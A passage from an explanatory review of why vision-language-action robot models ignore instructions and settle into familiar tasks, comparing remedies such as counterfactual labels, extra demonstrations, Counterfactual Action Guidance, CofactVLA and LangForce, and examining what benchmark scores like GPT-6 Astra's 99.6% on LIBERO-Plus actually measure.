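| Keep moving along something | 27/45 | 2/45 | 8/45 |
| Move relative to something | 17/45 | 14/45 | 11/45 |
| All | 68/135 | 23/135 | 26/135 |

The success rate was 50% with counterfactual labels and 17% without, a gap of 33 percentage points, although Glossop and colleagues give it as 27. The VLA without the labels tended to drive sensibly and avoid obstacles whatever the instruction, which was occasionally enough to succeed, as in "move between the rows of chairs". It didn't always ignore the instruction, however, since it passed a pillar on the requested side in all ten trials, while the VLA with counterfactual labels did so in only two.

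The low score in the last column suggests that the gain comes partly from training the VLA on the combined output of the vision-language model and the policy for simple commands, not just from having those two models. The VLA without counterfactual labels also had fewer examples, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of alternative instructions from the benefit of more data. In language inference, ordinary examples were as useful as the same number of edited ones. Ordinary recordings are less likely to be a substitute here, because more paths with one instruction per scene would leave the cue intact, but the study didn't test this.

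CAST generates movements but not the images the camera would have recorded along the way. The VLA learns how to begin a left turn from the recorded image, but it gets no examples from the positions the turn leads to. Glossop and colleagues think this may be why the robot struggled with moving obstacles. When a person walked in front of it in daytime tests, its success rate fell from 63% to 37%, often because it avoided the person and then didn't return to its task.

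### Picking up the right object among distractors

The tests with a robot arm used six tasks, ten times each. Without other objects on the table, the VLA with counterfactual labels succeeded 35 times out of 60 and the one without them 32 times, so they were about equally skilled. The researchers then added distractors, which made it impossible to tell from the image alone what the task was. These are the successes out of ten with distractors present:

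| Task | With counterfactual labels | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the mushroom | 5 | 3 |
| Reach for the carrot | 9 | 8 |
| Pick up the frog | 4 | 0 |
| Put the mushroom in the pot | 8 | 0 |
| Put the mushroom on the cloth | 2 | 0 |
| Put the mushroom on the plate | 4 | 8 |

The rows add up to 32 successes for the VLA with counterfactual labels against 19, or 53% against 32%. That is about 1.7 times the success rate, though Glossop and colleagues describe it as doubled. (Their printed total for the VLA with counterfactual labels is 35, which would make it 1.8 times.) More than half of the difference comes from the pot. In the last three rows of the right-hand column, the robot seems to favour the plate whatever the instruction, although Glossop and colleagues say it often wavers between possible targets. With ten trials per task, the overall gain is fairly convincing, but the differences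 between tasks may be partly chance.

### Recording more than one task per scene

A few real demonstrations of other tasks can help a great deal. Fang and colleagues gave their robot arm 20 demonstrations of the main task in each scene and zero, one or two of each alternative task. They tested four of the alternatives, ten times each. The π0.5 model succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no extra demonstrations, 8 with one per alternative and 22 with two. The extra demonstrations took little work, but somebody had to know in advance which tasks users would ask for.

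Lian and colleagues recommend prioritizing ambiguous scenes when collecting data, so that models need the instruction to decide what to do. LIBERO's Goal suite already has such a scene, and VLAs trained on it choose correctly among its ten instructions. But they may still learn something too narrow. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) moved a bowl in that scene to six new positions, 22.5 to 47.5 cm from its training position. π0 succeeded every time with the bowl in its training position but never reached it in the new ones. π0.5's success rate ranged from 0% to 90% across the new positions.

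In such cases the instruction seems to select a memorised movement, and the robot uses the image too little. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports a similar pattern in π0.5 and another VLA, GR00T-N1.7. Both scored at least 42 points lower on swapped and altered versions of LIBERO's tasks than on the originals, while irrelevant changes lowered their scores less. Training data therefore needs to combine different instructions for the same scene with different object positions. CAST's recordings come from many real places, which probably provides some of this variety.

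### Strengthening the instruction during use

Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), Fang and colleagues' own remedy, needs no new demonstrations. At each step, the program computes one movement with the instruction and one without it. The difference between them is an estimate of the instruction's effect, which the program then enlarges:

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

Here a₀ is the movement without the instruction, a₁ is the movement with it, and ω controls the strength. Setting ω to 1 gives the original model. Suppose the robot would move 10 mm left, towards the familiar object, without the instruction, but 8 mm left and 3 mm forward with it. With ω = 1.5, it moves 7 mm left and 4.5 mm forward.

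There are two ways to get a₀. The program can blank out the instruction in the same VLA, or it can use a separate model that the researchers have trained on images alone. These are the percentages of LIBERO-CF trials in which the robot did each task, including results for a fourth model, X-VLA:

| Model | Instructed task, no CAG | Instructed, blanked | Instructed, separate model | Old task, no CAG | Old, blanked | Old, separate model |
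|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 78.6 | 76.3 | 41.0 |
| π0 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 10.4 | 45.0 | 27.6 | 25.8 |
| π0.5 | 13.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 60.9 | 43.5 | 36.2 |
| X-VLA | 13.8 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 39.3 | 42.6 | 31.1 |

With the separate model, π0.5 did the old task 24.7 points less often but the instructed one only 8.5 points more often. For OpenVLA-OFT, the old behaviour nearly halved, but the robot hardly did the instructed task any more often. CAG can weaken a habit but can't teach the robot a new skill. It amplifies the instruction's effect on the movement, so it can't help if there is no effect. On the real arm, where π0.5 had seen most of the alternative tasks once, CAG raised success by an average of 17.2 points. In the test with three cups, though, the robot still went for the middle cup in seven of the ten trials where it should have taken the left one.

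CAG also works alongside extra demonstrations. In the 40-trial comparison, it raised successes from 3 to 8 with no extra demonstrations, from 8 to 20 with one, and from 22 to 30 with two. It increased the time to compute each batch of movements from 80 to about 130 milliseconds.

Fang and colleagues also tried training a single VLA with some of its instructions randomly blanked, so that it could produce both movements. On the LIBERO-CF tasks with background objects, this reduced success at the instructed task to 3.7%, from 24.4% without blanking. Hiding objects at random had helped policies for Atari games, but here the training hid the instruction, which is the cause of the correct action, so the model learned to act without it.

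### CofactVLA and LangForce

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CofactVLA*, object that subtracting one movement from another can amplify noise as well as the instruction's effect. Their method also computes a movement without the instruction, but it enlarges only the part of the instructed movement that is at right angles to that one. In the example above, the leftward part stays at 8 mm and the forward part grows from 3 mm to 9 mm at the strength they use. The real method applies this to the small steps by which π0.5 turns random noise into a movement. The formula outweighs the pull towards the familiar object but leaves it in place, although the paper describes this as removing the visual bias. If the correct object were in exactly the opposite direction from the familiar one, the instructed movement would have no part at right angles to enlarge.

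A second part of CofactVLA finds directions in which the model's internal features vary more without the instruction than with it, and reduces the features along those directions.

On a real robot arm with four tasks, CofactVLA averaged 90.8% success, compared with 71.0% for π0.5. When the researchers changed the scenes, CofactVLA fell to 75.8% and π0.5 to 23.5%. The changes included a checked tablecloth, extra objects and reworded instructions, but the tasks were still the ones used in training. CofactVLA therefore handled changed scenes well, and in the tests with similar objects the robot also had to pay some attention to the instruction. These tests don't show what the robot does when given a new task in a familiar scene. The direct comparison with CAG, in which CofactVLA scored 98.5% and CAG 97.5%, used ordinary LIBERO, where a model can do well without the instruction.

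LangForce instead adds a training term that rewards the model when its internal representation of the action makes the instruction easier to predict than the image alone does. A movement that would suit any instruction earns no reward from this term. In a real-world test with four vegetables in the same scene, successful trials rose from 71 to 97 out of 120. The method adds no computation once the robot is in use.

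The newest results on LIBERO-CF are for world action models, which predict how the scene will change as well as what the robot should do. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) reports that a method called LDS made every world action model tested do the instructed task more often and the old one less often, while largely preserving performance on LIBERO's original tasks.

### What GPT-6 Astra's 99.6% measures

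In November 2026, Guo and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, reached 99.6% on LIBERO-Plus through prompting alone. The model outputs occasional target positions instead of a continuous movement, so it can't use their correction module. When a human operator takes over, the program records the robot's position at the start and end of the takeover and adds both to the next prompt, together with the model's last output. Two or three takeovers were often enough to stop a particular type of failure.

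The 99.6% score is for one task, putting a mug into a microwave, and the model already scored 94.8% on it without the corrections. Only the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position varied. For comparison, *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another robot model, ABot-M0, scored 80.0% across all 10,030 variants in LIBERO-Plus.

The full *LIBERO-Plus* benchmark (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies the wording of instructions but not the task, so it doesn't test whether a robot ignores them. For example, it rewords "push the plate to the front of the stove" as "make sure the plate ends up at the front of the stove", and a robot that ignores both sentences and pushes the plate passes both times. OpenVLA-OFT scored 79.5% on this part of the benchmark. In a separate experiment, Fei and colleagues changed both the instruction and the goal, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce,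 and OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell almost to zero.

GPT-6 Astra's score on the mug task doesn't show whether it would follow a changed instruction. It may well do so, since nobody fine-tuned it on LIBERO's demonstrations and it has had less opportunity to learn which task belongs to which scene. *Language2Drive* (2026) uses a more suitable test for driving models. It starts the same traffic scene twice, changing only the passenger's request, for example from turning left to going straight on. Both manoeuvres are safe and possible, and a car that ignores the request can get at most one of them right.
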